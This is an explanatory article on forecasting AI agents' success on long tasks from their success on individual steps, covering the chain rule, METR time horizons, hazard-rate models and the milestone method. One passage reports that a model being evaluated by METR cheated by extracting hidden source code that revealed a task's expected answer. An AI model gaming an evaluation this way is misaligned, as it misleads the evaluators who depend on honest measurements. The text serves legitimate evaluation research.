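# Forecasting success on long AI tasks from success on their steps

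## Why a long task is estimated from its parts

An AI agent is a language model combined with software (a scaffold, or harness) that prompts the model repeatedly and lets it take actions such as running commands, opening web pages and editing files. Developers and outside evaluators test an agent by giving it a task and checking whether it finishes. Some tasks are so long or hard that the agent almost never finishes, and evaluators would need more tests than they can practically run to see enough successes to measure a rate. They instead measure the agent's success on parts of the task and use those results to estimate its success rate on the whole.

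The end-to-end success rate is the share of runs in which an agent, starting from the beginning and without help, reaches the final goal. A run is judged by its result, whatever the agent reports. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a booking. The run succeeded only if a reservation exists in the database. The rate also depends on the whole set-up, not just the model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical tasks such as building an operating-system kernel from source, Anthropic found a gap of 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources.

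An agent that succeeds once in a thousand runs is useless for most commercial purposes, but it can still matter to evaluators of dangerous capabilities. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, list bioweapons, cyberattacks and autonomous replication among the risks from advanced agents, and note that even a low probability of success on such tasks may be unacceptable. This is partly because one success can be enough, and the task can be attempted many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability P, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − P)^n. With P at one in a thousand, a hundred attempts give a 9.5% chance and a thousand give 63%.

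*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, so a test can miss a behaviour that will certainly appear in use. Similarly, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) notes that if a billion people run agents at once, a one-in-a-billion accident, such as an agent deleting a production database, could happen many times.

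### What direct counting costs

An evaluator can estimate P directly by running the task many times and dividing successes by runs. The first success takes 1/P runs on average, or 1,000 runs if P is one in a thousand. But after 1,000 runs there is still a 37% chance of having seen no successes, and it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At eight hours a run, that comes to 24,000 hours of agent time.

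Even a single success gives only a rough estimate of the rate. One success in 1,000 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about one in 40,000 to one in 180. If the true rate is one in 1,000, reducing the standard error to a tenth of that rate would take around 100,000 runs.

More often every run fails. The observed rate is then zero, which is no reason to think that the true rate is. If the true rate is P, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − P)^N. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives P ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small P, the logarithm of 1 − P is about −P. Any rate above 3/N would have produced such an unbroken record less than one time in twenty. So 100 failures support an upper bound of about 3%, and it takes 3,000 to get down to one in a thousand. (For small N the shortcut is a little pessimistic. Ten failures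 give 26% by the exact formula, against 30%.)

Medicine uses this "rule of three" for side effects that did not appear in a drug trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30 and pairs it with the question of how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies to tests of agents. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails every one of many trials, the most likely cause is a broken task. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns that bugs in an evaluation can hinder an agent, so that the pass rate alone understates its ability. The 3/N rule accounts for bad luck in the draw of runs, but not for faults in the evaluation, such as a grader that rejects correct answers.

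### The chain rule

Take a harmless task with three steps. A library wants a chart of its loans per month. The agent has to combine the records of four branches into one table, then compute monthly totals from the table, then draw a labelled chart of the totals. Suppose that in 1,000 complete runs the agent gets through the first step 800 times, through the first two 480 times and through all three 432 times. The end-to-end success rate is 43.2%, and there is a second way to write it:

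P(all three) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2)

= 800/1000 × 480/800 × 432/480

= 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.432

This is the chain rule of probability. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, so the rule holds for any fixed list of steps, regardless of how many there are, how much they differ in difficulty, or how strongly success at one depends on what happened at another. A longer task adds more factors, such as P(4 given 1, 2 and 3). Each factor after the first is a conditional success probability, the chance of passing a step given that the agent has passed all the steps before it. The product equals the end-to-end success rate if the task requires every step on the list and passing the last one means reaching the goal.

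Estimating a long task from its parts can take far fewer runs because each step succeeds much more often than the whole task. Suppose a task has three equally long steps, each with a conditional success probability of one in ten, so the whole task succeeds on average once in a thousand runs. An evaluator has enough compute for 100 complete runs. If she uses it all on complete runs, she has a 90% chance of seeing no success, since about 90 runs will fail at the first step and only about one will reach the third. If she instead starts the agent 100 times at the beginning of each step, she can expect about ten successes at each, and the product of the three observed rates has a standard error of roughly half its true value. That estimate is still crude, but she would need about 3,400 complete runs to match it by counting successes on the whole task.

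### What multiplication assumes

To start the agent at step 3, however, somebody has to put it there. The evaluator prepares a situation in which steps 1 and 2 are already complete, and measures how often the agent passes step 3 from that situation. This separately measured rate may or may not equal the conditional success probability in the chain rule. The rule itself needs no assumptions beyond a fixed list of steps, but replacing its factors with rates from separate tests, and reading the product as an end-to-end success rate, needs several. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, write most of them down as formal conditions on a chain of milestones, which are checkable intermediate results:

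- The task requires every step. If the agent can reach the goal by a route that skips one, the product leaves those successes out and comes out too low. Evaluators don't always foresee the routes: Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while working on a flight-booking problem, and so failed the test as written with a solution that was better for the customer.
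- The order is fixed. In the algebra order makes no difference, since the chain rule works for the steps in any sequence. In the measurement it does, because a prepared situation has particular steps complete and others not. Højmark and colleagues give the example of debugging a large codebase, where an agent could sensibly begin with any of several faults.
- The prepared starting situations resemble the ones the agent would reach by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call their version of this the transport assumption, and stress that the step tests do not check it.
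- Errors at different steps are unrelated, or else the measurement conditions on whatever connects them. If one hidden cause decides both of two steps, and favours the agent in a tenth of runs, then a tenth of runs succeed, while the two separately measured rates multiply to one in a hundred.
- A failed step ends the attempt. An agent that can try again, or go back and repair an earlier mistake, will do better than its single-try rates imply.

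Violations of these assumptions don't reliably cancel out. Alternative routes, flexible order and second chances all raise the true success rate above the product, so the product underestimates success, which is the worse error when the capability is dangerous. There is some evidence of this in practice. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, but when they graded only the final answer, the product was still below the measured success rate on most of them. Unrepresentative starting situations can make the product either too high or too low.

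The library task shows how. Suppose the evaluator never runs it from start to finish. She measures step 1 from the beginning and gets 80%. For step 2 she gives the agent a table that a librarian prepared, with every date in the same format, and it computes the totals correctly 90% of the time. For step 3 she supplies correct totals and again gets 90%. Her product is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648

against a true rate of 0.432. She is too high by half, although none of her three measurements contains an error.

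The trouble lies in the tables. When the agent does step 1 itself, its table passes the check as long as every loan is in it. Half of the tables that pass are as tidy as the librarian's. The other half carry the dates in four different formats, one per branch, and from those the agent gets the totals right only 30% of the time. Its conditional success probability at step 2 is therefore

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

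which is the factor in the chain rule. The evaluator measured something else, the chance of passing step 2 given a tidy table. More trials would not have helped her; they would have produced a more precise 0.9. With a different librarian the error could have gone the other way. If the prepared table had used column names that confused the agent, so that it passed only 45% of the time, the product would have been 0.324, too low by a quarter.

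Making the check at step 1 stricter, so that only tidy tables pass, gives an estimate that is again too low, for a different reason. With this check, 40% of runs pass step 1 and the 90% at step 2 is correct for those runs, so the product is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324. But in 1,000 runs the agent also makes 400 untidy tables, gets correct totals from 120 of them and a correct chart from 108 of those. The stricter check counts all 108 runs as failures, even though a tidy table is helpful but not required. A better fix is to start step 2 from a random sample of the tables that the agent made itself, which restores the success rate of 0.6 at step 2. This works only if the agent passes step 1 often enough to supply the sample.

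### Estimate, bound and forecast

A number that comes out of such a calculation can be any of three things, and much confusion comes from using one as another.

A figure calculated from a task's parts can be either a best estimate of today's success rate, which may be too high or too low, or an upper bound that the true rate is unlikely to exceed. After 100 failed runs, the direct estimate is zero and the 95% upper bound is about 3%, and the bound is much more useful to someone deciding whether to release a model. An estimate requires the separately measured rates to be close to the conditional success probabilities, while a bound only requires them to be no lower. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that this requirement for a bound must hold after every possible history of the attempts so far, not just on average. The evaluator's 0.648 for the library task is a poor estimate that happens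 to lie above the true rate, though her measurements didn't guarantee that it would.

Even a sound upper bound on a success rate applies only to one agent in one set-up. Evaluations don't establish a ceiling on what the underlying model could do with a better harness or more time. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which presents a theoretical model of this kind of testing, treats the results as an estimate of a lower bound on what frontier systems can do. A success demonstrates an ability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators did not manage to draw it out.

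The third thing is a forecast, which is about conditions nobody has tested yet. Jones and colleagues kept the model fixed and forecast from a small set of queries to a much larger one. They estimated the probability that each query in the small set draws out a harmful answer, then extrapolated from the highest of these to the worst query in the larger set. When they went from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. They assumed that both sets come from the same distribution.

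A forecast for a later model also needs an assumption about how fast each step's success rate will rise, and multiplying the steps' rates together magnifies any error in that assumption. If a new model raises the conditional success probability of each of three steps from 10% to 20%, the end-to-end success rate goes from one in 1,000 to one in 125. Højmark and colleagues note that slight improvements in an agent's error rate can therefore look like a new capability emerging suddenly. An evaluator who watched the old model fail 3,000 times in a row could correctly have put its rate below about one in 1,000, but the new model's rate would be eight times that limit.

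## Equal steps, task length and the rate of failure

The simplest forecast for a long task treats all of its steps as alike. Suppose an agent that has passed every earlier step always has the same chance p of passing the next one. The chain rule then multiplies the same number n times, and the end-to-end success rate is

P = p^n

An agent with p = 0.99 completes a 10-step task 90% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. To use the formula, an evaluator only has to measure the agent's step accuracy and use it as p. Step accuracy is the share of single steps the agent does correctly, whatever happened in earlier steps. Using it as p is safe if the steps are equally hard, success at one step is independent of success at the others, and the agent never repairs a step it got wrong.

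The formula also gives the longest task that the agent can complete at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^n equal to s and taking logarithms gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), and so

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

At p = 0.99 this comes to about 69 steps for a success rate of 50%, 22 steps for 80% and a single step for 99%. When errors are rare, ln(p) is very nearly minus the error rate, so the length at 50% is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

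Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that this makes progress on long tasks easy to miss. For the 50% length to grow from 8 steps to 16, 32, 64 and 128, step accuracy only has to rise from 91.7% to 95.8%, 97.9%, 98.9% and 99.5%. Each doubling needs about half the improvement of the one before. Someone who looked only at short tests would see the gains shrink, even though the 50% length kept doubling.

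### Sensitivity to the measured accuracy

Because of the same sensitivity, a small error in the measured p causes a large error in the forecast. On a 50-step task, p = 0.90 gives a success rate of 0.5% and p = 0.99 gives 60%. On a 100-step task, values of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 give 5%, 13% and 37%. As a rule of thumb, the relative error in P is n times the relative error in p, so at 100 steps an error of one percentage point in p produces an error in P about as large as P itself.

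Suppose an evaluator grades 200 single steps and finds four mistakes. She estimates p at 98% and forecasts a 13% chance of success on a 100-step task. But four mistakes in 200 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any accuracy between 95.0% and 99.5%, and across that range the forecast runs from 0.6% to 58%. She would have to grade about 20,000 steps to reduce the forecast's standard error to a tenth of the forecast itself. Counting successes in about 650 complete runs would give the same precision, so grading single steps saves her rather little at this success rate, though the saving grows as success becomes rarer.

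Grading more steps doesn't correct for a grader that makes mistakes, even mistakes too rare to notice on a short benchmark. If the agent's real accuracy is 99% per step and the grader rejects one correct step in a hundred, the measured accuracy is 98%, and the forecast chance of success over 100 steps drops from 37% to 13%.

### Unequal steps

Real tasks mix routine steps with hard ones. If an agent always passes nine steps of a ten-step task and passes the tenth one time in ten, its average step accuracy is (9 × 1 + 0.1) / 10 = 0.91. Assuming this accuracy for every step gives a forecast of 0.91^10, or 39%. The true success rate is 10%, because the agent completes the task only when it passes the hard step.

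When every step has equal weight in the average, the error always goes in this direction, because the product of n positive numbers is at most their ordinary average raised to the power n. The two are equal only if all the numbers are equal. The geometric mean gives the right answer, and here it is the tenth root of 0.1, or 0.794. But an evaluator can compute it only if she knows the success rate of each step, and then she can just multiply those rates.

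Small differences in success rate between steps barely affect the forecast. If half the steps of a 100-step task have a success rate of 97% and half have 99%, the task's true success rate is 13.2%, while the forecast from the 98% average is 13.3%. Large errors come from bottlenecks, steps that fail much more often than the rest, and these can be completely hidden by a good overall score.

When the evaluator pools steps from runs that stop at the first failure, her average also depends on where the hard step comes. If it comes first in the same ten-step task, 100 runs produce 100 attempts at the hard step, of which 10 pass, and those 10 runs then pass 90 easy steps in total. The pooled accuracy is 100/190, or 53%, and raising it to the tenth power gives a forecast of 0.2%. The agent still succeeds 10% of the time, so the forecast is now sixty times too low, whereas before it was four times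 too high.

### LeCun's argument about compounding errors

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun used the formula p^n to argue that such models have a basic flaw. If each token has some small, fixed chance of taking the answer off course, the chance that the whole answer is right shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer.

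The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. Sinha and colleagues derive their length formula from two similar assumptions. The first is that every step has the same accuracy, independent of the other steps. The second is that the model never corrects itself, so any single error makes the task fail.

Neither holds in general, and one result is hard to reconcile with them when the steps are tokens. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then a list of words whose numbers the models had to look up and add to a running total. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not complete even four steps. DeepSeek-R1, a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, completed over 100 in a single turn. Reasoning adds many tokens, so R1 should have done worse if the error rate per token were fixed. Its training may also have lowered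 the error rate, but the number of tokens isn't a good measure of how many chances a model has to fail.

Step accuracy can also fall during a run. In the same experiment, with one step per turn and no written reasoning, the best of the tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models was nearly perfect on the first step, but its task accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. A forecast based only on first-step accuracy would therefore have been far too high here.

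LeCun's argument shows only that an agent that cannot repair its mistakes needs an error rate per step well below one in n to complete n steps reliably. Measurements are needed to determine whether a given agent meets this requirement.

### Length in human working time

For most work, the number of steps depends on how the evaluator divides the task. One evaluator might count "fix the bug" as a single step, while another might count twenty steps of reading, editing and testing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, avoids this problem by measuring a task's length as the time a skilled person takes to do it. The measure comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and was motivated partly by the observation that agents often have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps.

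METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where nobody has produced a usable time, it falls back on estimates. It then runs an agent several times on every task, marks each run as a pass or a fail, and fits a curve to the results. In a March analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) sets out the curve in a form equivalent to

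P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task in human time, h is the 50% time horizon (the length at which the agent succeeds half the time), and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic, because it is a logistic curve in the logarithm of length. The odds of failure, meaning failures per success, are simply (t/h)^β. On the suite of the 2025 paper the average slope was such that each doubling of length multiplied those odds by about 1.8, going by the figure in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*

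METR has used two editions of its task suite for these figures. The original had 170 tasks, including 14 of eight hours or more. Time Horizon 1.1, which METR (2026) introduced in January, has about 230, including 31 of that length. Horizons from the two editions are not strictly comparable.

Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. According to METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

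METR also excludes the kind of task that p^n describes most exactly. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. The parts of its long tasks are meant to be connected, as in debugging a complex system where each repair uncovers new faults.

### A constant rate of failure

Human working time allows a version of p^n that doesn't depend on how anyone divides the task. Let r be the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of task length given no failure so far. Cut a task of length t into n equal pieces, so small that the chance of failing in each is r × t/n. The agent passes them all with probability (1 − r × t/n)^n, and as the pieces get smaller this approaches e^(−r × t). Success decays exponentially with length, as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample decays with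 time. The 50% horizon h is then a half-life, equal to ln(2)/r, and the formula becomes

P(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant hazard as an explanation of METR's results. Because the hazard is the same throughout a task, the chance of completing an hour's work doesn't depend on whether it is treated as one piece, six pieces of ten minutes, or one piece of twenty minutes and forty of one minute. Doubling the length of a task squares the success probability, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a sixteen-hour one. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that counts as able to do an eight-hour task doesn't also count as able to do a sixteen-hour task by doing two eight-hour tasks in a row.

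The constant hazard also fixes the horizon at every other success rate. The length at success rate s is ln(s)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. For 80% the ratio is 0.322, for 90% it is 0.152, for 99% it is 0.0145 (one part in 69) and for 99.9% it is 0.00144 (one part in 693). An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, a 99% horizon of 52 seconds and a 99.9% horizon of 5 seconds. (Ord's essay prints 1/70 for both of the last two ratios, evidently a slip.)

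Ord drew the exponential curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted roughly as well as METR's curve, better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred it because it has one adjustable number instead of two. He did not formally compare the two curves, and he left open whether the pattern would hold on other tasks. He thought that if it did, it would suggest that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

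The people in METR's data didn't fit the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded about 6% of the time on twelve-hour tasks, but their success rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but also that the curve might be an artefact of pooling people of different ability.

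The squaring rule fails where extra length doesn't add steps. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos of under two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the rule held for video length, the second figure would be at most about 5%. METR suspects that answering questions about longer videos doesn't take more basic steps, so it leaves out of its main analysis any benchmark on which length is only weakly related to success.

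### A rate of failure that falls

In a January reanalysis of METR's data, Hamilton (2026) allowed the hazard rate to change with length. He used the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients last, which adds a shape parameter k to the exponential curve. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

P(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is above 1, the hazard rises with length, as it does for parts that wear out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent far into a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start. At k = 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the length doubles.

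Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. They were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but k did not correlate with model size. Hamilton warns that the two parameters are correlated and that there is little data, especially for weak models that fail almost immediately.

The table shows what these values of k would mean for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. The last column uses METR's log-logistic curve with the average slope from its original suite.

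| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.37 | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 86% | 97% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% | 23% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% | 14% |

A lower k means worse results on short tasks and better results on long ones. The bottom row matters most for dangerous capabilities, because evaluators need to know whether an agent might occasionally complete a task far longer than those it usually completes. If the true k is 0.6 and an evaluator assumes a constant hazard, her estimate of the success rate on an eight-hour task is too low by a factor of more than twenty.

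The Weibull curve with k = 0.6 and the log-logistic curve are much harder to tell apart, differing by at most about three percentage points between 15 minutes and four hours. Hamilton found that the two fit METR's data about equally well. By a standard measure of fit, the Weibull was better for seven models and the log-logistic for seven. The log-logistic was slightly better in a joint analysis of all the models.

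Ord changed his mind within two weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. He was persuaded because the estimate of k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it contains.

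Hamilton estimates k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, whereas Ord describes the values for AI models as clustering around 0.6. The difference matters in practice because the 80% horizon is 28% of the 50% horizon at k = 0.9, but 15% at k = 0.6. The 99% horizon is about 1/110 of the 50% horizon at k = 0.9 and about 1/1,160 at k = 0.6.

The choice between the Weibull and the log-logistic also matters at high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull fit gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the log-logistic fit does. He considers the Weibull slightly more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 tasks. METR says it does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few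 broken tasks could distort the result.

The uncertainty also affects forecasts of when agents will become reliable. METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If horizons at every success rate grow at that pace and the hazard is constant, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about two years after the 50% horizon does. With k = 0.6, the lag is almost three and a half years.

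### The ratio in METR's published horizons

If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon. METR publishes both horizons, so anyone can check this. Ord quotes the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread by tdo (2025), gives those for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 also appears, rounded to 4 hours 50 minutes, in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers.

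| Model | Edition of the suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Original | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | Original | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | Original | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | 11 h 59 min | a little over 1 h | about 0.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.1 | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 0.19 |

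Every ratio is below 0.322, as expected if the hazard falls. But METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so the ratio measures only the curve's slope, which is sensitive to how the curve is fitted. METR found that its fitting procedure had mistakenly penalized steep slopes until March 2026. The penalty made all the curves slightly too shallow, raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered 80% horizons in general. The ratios from the original suite are therefore probably somewhat too low.

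A handful of failures on very easy tasks has a larger effect. A log-logistic curve makes failure on a one-minute task almost impossible for a strong agent, so fitting such a failure flattens the whole curve. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results to success on every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, which raised the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from about a tenth to more than a fifth.

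Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, because each length then includes tasks that are really shorter or longer. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Its tentative correction would lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, which would multiply the ratio by 1.7. The ratio for Opus 4.6 would then be about 0.17, still well below 0.322, though METR could not rule out much larger or smaller corrections.

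If all the human times were too long or too short by the same factor, both horizons would shift together and their ratio would stay the same. Such errors could be large. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as big as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

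The differences between models in the table deserve little weight. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, because its 50% horizon was long and its 80% horizon was unremarkable. Hamilton's estimate instead gave it a k like that of other models, which puzzled Ord. METR's March analysis suggests that the differences are noise. METR left out one family of related tasks at a time and checked how well various curves predicted the results on it. A log-logistic curve with a single slope for all models predicted them best. Giving each model its own slope, the only way the ratio can vary between models, made the predictions slightly worse. The Weibull did about as well as most of the other log-logistic versions.

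The horizons of newer models are harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on suite 1.1 in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. METR also regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable on this suite, which is why the table has only a lower bound for Mythos Preview. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America.

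OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a check that doesn't depend on METR's suite or its fitted curve. It gives internal estimates of agents' success rates on research tasks that take humans two to four hours and on tasks that take four to eight. The longer tasks take twice as much human work, so with a constant hazard their success rate should be roughly the square of the rate for the shorter ones. In March, agents succeeded on 23% of the shorter tasks, which predicts 5% for the longer ones, but the reported rate was 13%. In October, they succeeded on 46% of the shorter tasks, which predicts 21% for the longer ones, but the reported rate was 35%. A Weibull curve with k = 0.6 comes much closer, predicting 11% for March and 31% for October.

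The data from both months therefore fit a falling hazard far better than a constant one. However, the task lengths are estimates, and the two bands may contain different kinds of work. The kind of work could matter a lot, because OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

### What a pass-fail record leaves out

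METR's data include the length of each task and whether the agent passed or failed, but not when the agent went wrong. A failed run on an eight-hour task might have gone off course in the first minute or the last. In a medical survival study, by contrast, researchers record when each patient dies, so they can count how many of those alive after one year died during the second year.

Ord and Hamilton estimate hazard rates by comparing different tasks. If an agent passes 50% of one-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks, they treat the difference as the share of runs that survive the first hour of a two-hour task and fail in the second. This works only if the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a whole one-hour task. They therefore infer that the hazard falls during a run, which nobody has observed directly.

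Other processes would produce the same curve. Suppose an agent misunderstands the instructions one time in ten, however long the task, and otherwise fails at a constant rate. The fixed risk then accounts for most failures on short tasks but few on long ones, so the hazard appears to fall with length even though the agent's failure rate stays constant once it starts work. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also produce a falling hazard, as can an agent that repairs some of its mistakes.

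A constant chance of failure per minute can't fully explain METR's results for GPT-5. If the model had a 50% chance of success on every task near its horizon, it would succeed on all eight tries for only one task in 256. METR found that it did so for about a third of them. The failures must therefore be concentrated in particular tasks, which a curve fitted to average success rates cannot show.

The explanations also lead to different forecasts for a particular long task. If failures come from misunderstanding the instructions, an evaluator who sees the agent start correctly can expect much better odds for the rest of the run. If the hazard per minute is constant, a correct start doesn't change those odds. To find out which explanation is closer to the truth, she has to check intermediate results and note how far each failed run got.

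## Measuring success milestone by milestone

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a way to estimate the success rate on a whole task from intermediate checks of this kind. They were testing agents for dangerous capabilities, and some of the tasks were too hard for the agents to complete even once. Højmark and colleagues later compared the method's estimates with measured success rates, and they call it the milestone method.

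### The procedure

The DeepMind researchers begin by running the whole task several times. If any run succeeds, they use the observed rate. Otherwise they estimate the rate in five steps:

1. They choose milestones that the agent has to pass in a fixed order. In a task about setting up a Bitcoin wallet, the agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address.
2. They prepare a starting situation for each milestone, with all the earlier milestones complete. An agent tested on generating an address begins with the software installed and a wallet in place.
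3. They run the agent from each starting situation until it passes the milestone or fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues put the number at ten runs per milestone.
4. At each milestone, they divide the successes by the runs.
5. They multiply the results.

If an agent passed the three wallet milestones in 5, 2 and 1 of its ten runs, its estimated end-to-end success rate would be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%.

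The DeepMind researchers use a Bayesian version of the last two steps, which adds an upper limit and still gives a number when every run at a milestone fails. Without its prior, the Bayesian estimate equals the plain product. If the agent makes no progress at a milestone, they can also have an expert help it and convert the amount of help into a probability.

The third step needs a rule for when the agent has failed, because a stuck agent may keep working indefinitely. An evaluator can watch the run and stop it, or limit the number of actions per milestone. But Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, warn that stages started separately may get more time and retries in total than a complete run does. The product can then be too high even if every starting situation is realistic.

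### Where each run starts

The DeepMind researchers prepared their starting situations from golden solutions, which are correct solutions written by a human. To test the third milestone, they completed the first two by following the golden solution, then let the agent take over.

Højmark and colleagues mostly used the agent's own successes as starting points instead. They ran the agent 100 times up to the first milestone and saved every run that passed. They then ran it 100 times at the second milestone, each time continuing from a saved run picked at random. The runs that passed the second milestone became the starting points for the third, and so on.

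As in the library task, the chain rule justifies the agent's own successes. Its factor for the second milestone is an average over all the states the agent might be in after passing the first, weighted by how often it gets into each:

P(2 given 1) = sum over all states x of P(x given 1) × P(2 from x)

A random sample of the agent's own successes gives each state roughly its proper weight in the average. A golden solution instead gives the success rate from a single state, which the agent may rarely or never reach by itself.

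Højmark and colleagues limited each complete run to 30 messages, so the state they saved included the text of the run and the number of messages left, as well as the files on the agent's computer. The agent continued from that state, so one that took 25 messages to pass the first milestone had only five left for the rest. A golden start with a fresh allowance of messages would remove this handicap.

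Different agents also reach different states. In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) compared two versions of a model on household tasks in a text simulator. One version learned by imitating demonstrations, and the other also went through reinforcement learning, which rewards success. Within the allowed number of actions, the second version reached a state two actions from success about six times as often as the first.

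Liu and Qian separated reaching such a state from finishing the task by copying each state exactly, with its history and remaining actions, and letting both versions continue from the copies. Reinforcement learning had improved both abilities. Liu and Qian also measured how often each version finished from a separate set of states that neither had produced. Those rates, combined with how often each version reached such a state, accounted for most of the extra gain from using the improved version for both halves of a task. Starting states from another source can therefore work reasonably well, at least when success is only two actions away.

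An evaluator can write golden solutions once and reuse them for every new model, and can test late milestones even if the agent never passes the early ones. Højmark and colleagues used a golden solution when the agent never passed a milestone, because they had no successes to sample from. But their early trials showed that starting the agent from a golden solution could push an estimate either up or down.

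### How much the variance falls

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent has a conditional success probability of 1/20 at each, so it completes the task once in 400 runs on average. An evaluator who makes 100 complete runs has a 78% chance of seeing no success and estimating the rate at zero. If she sees one success, her estimate is 1%, which is four times too high.
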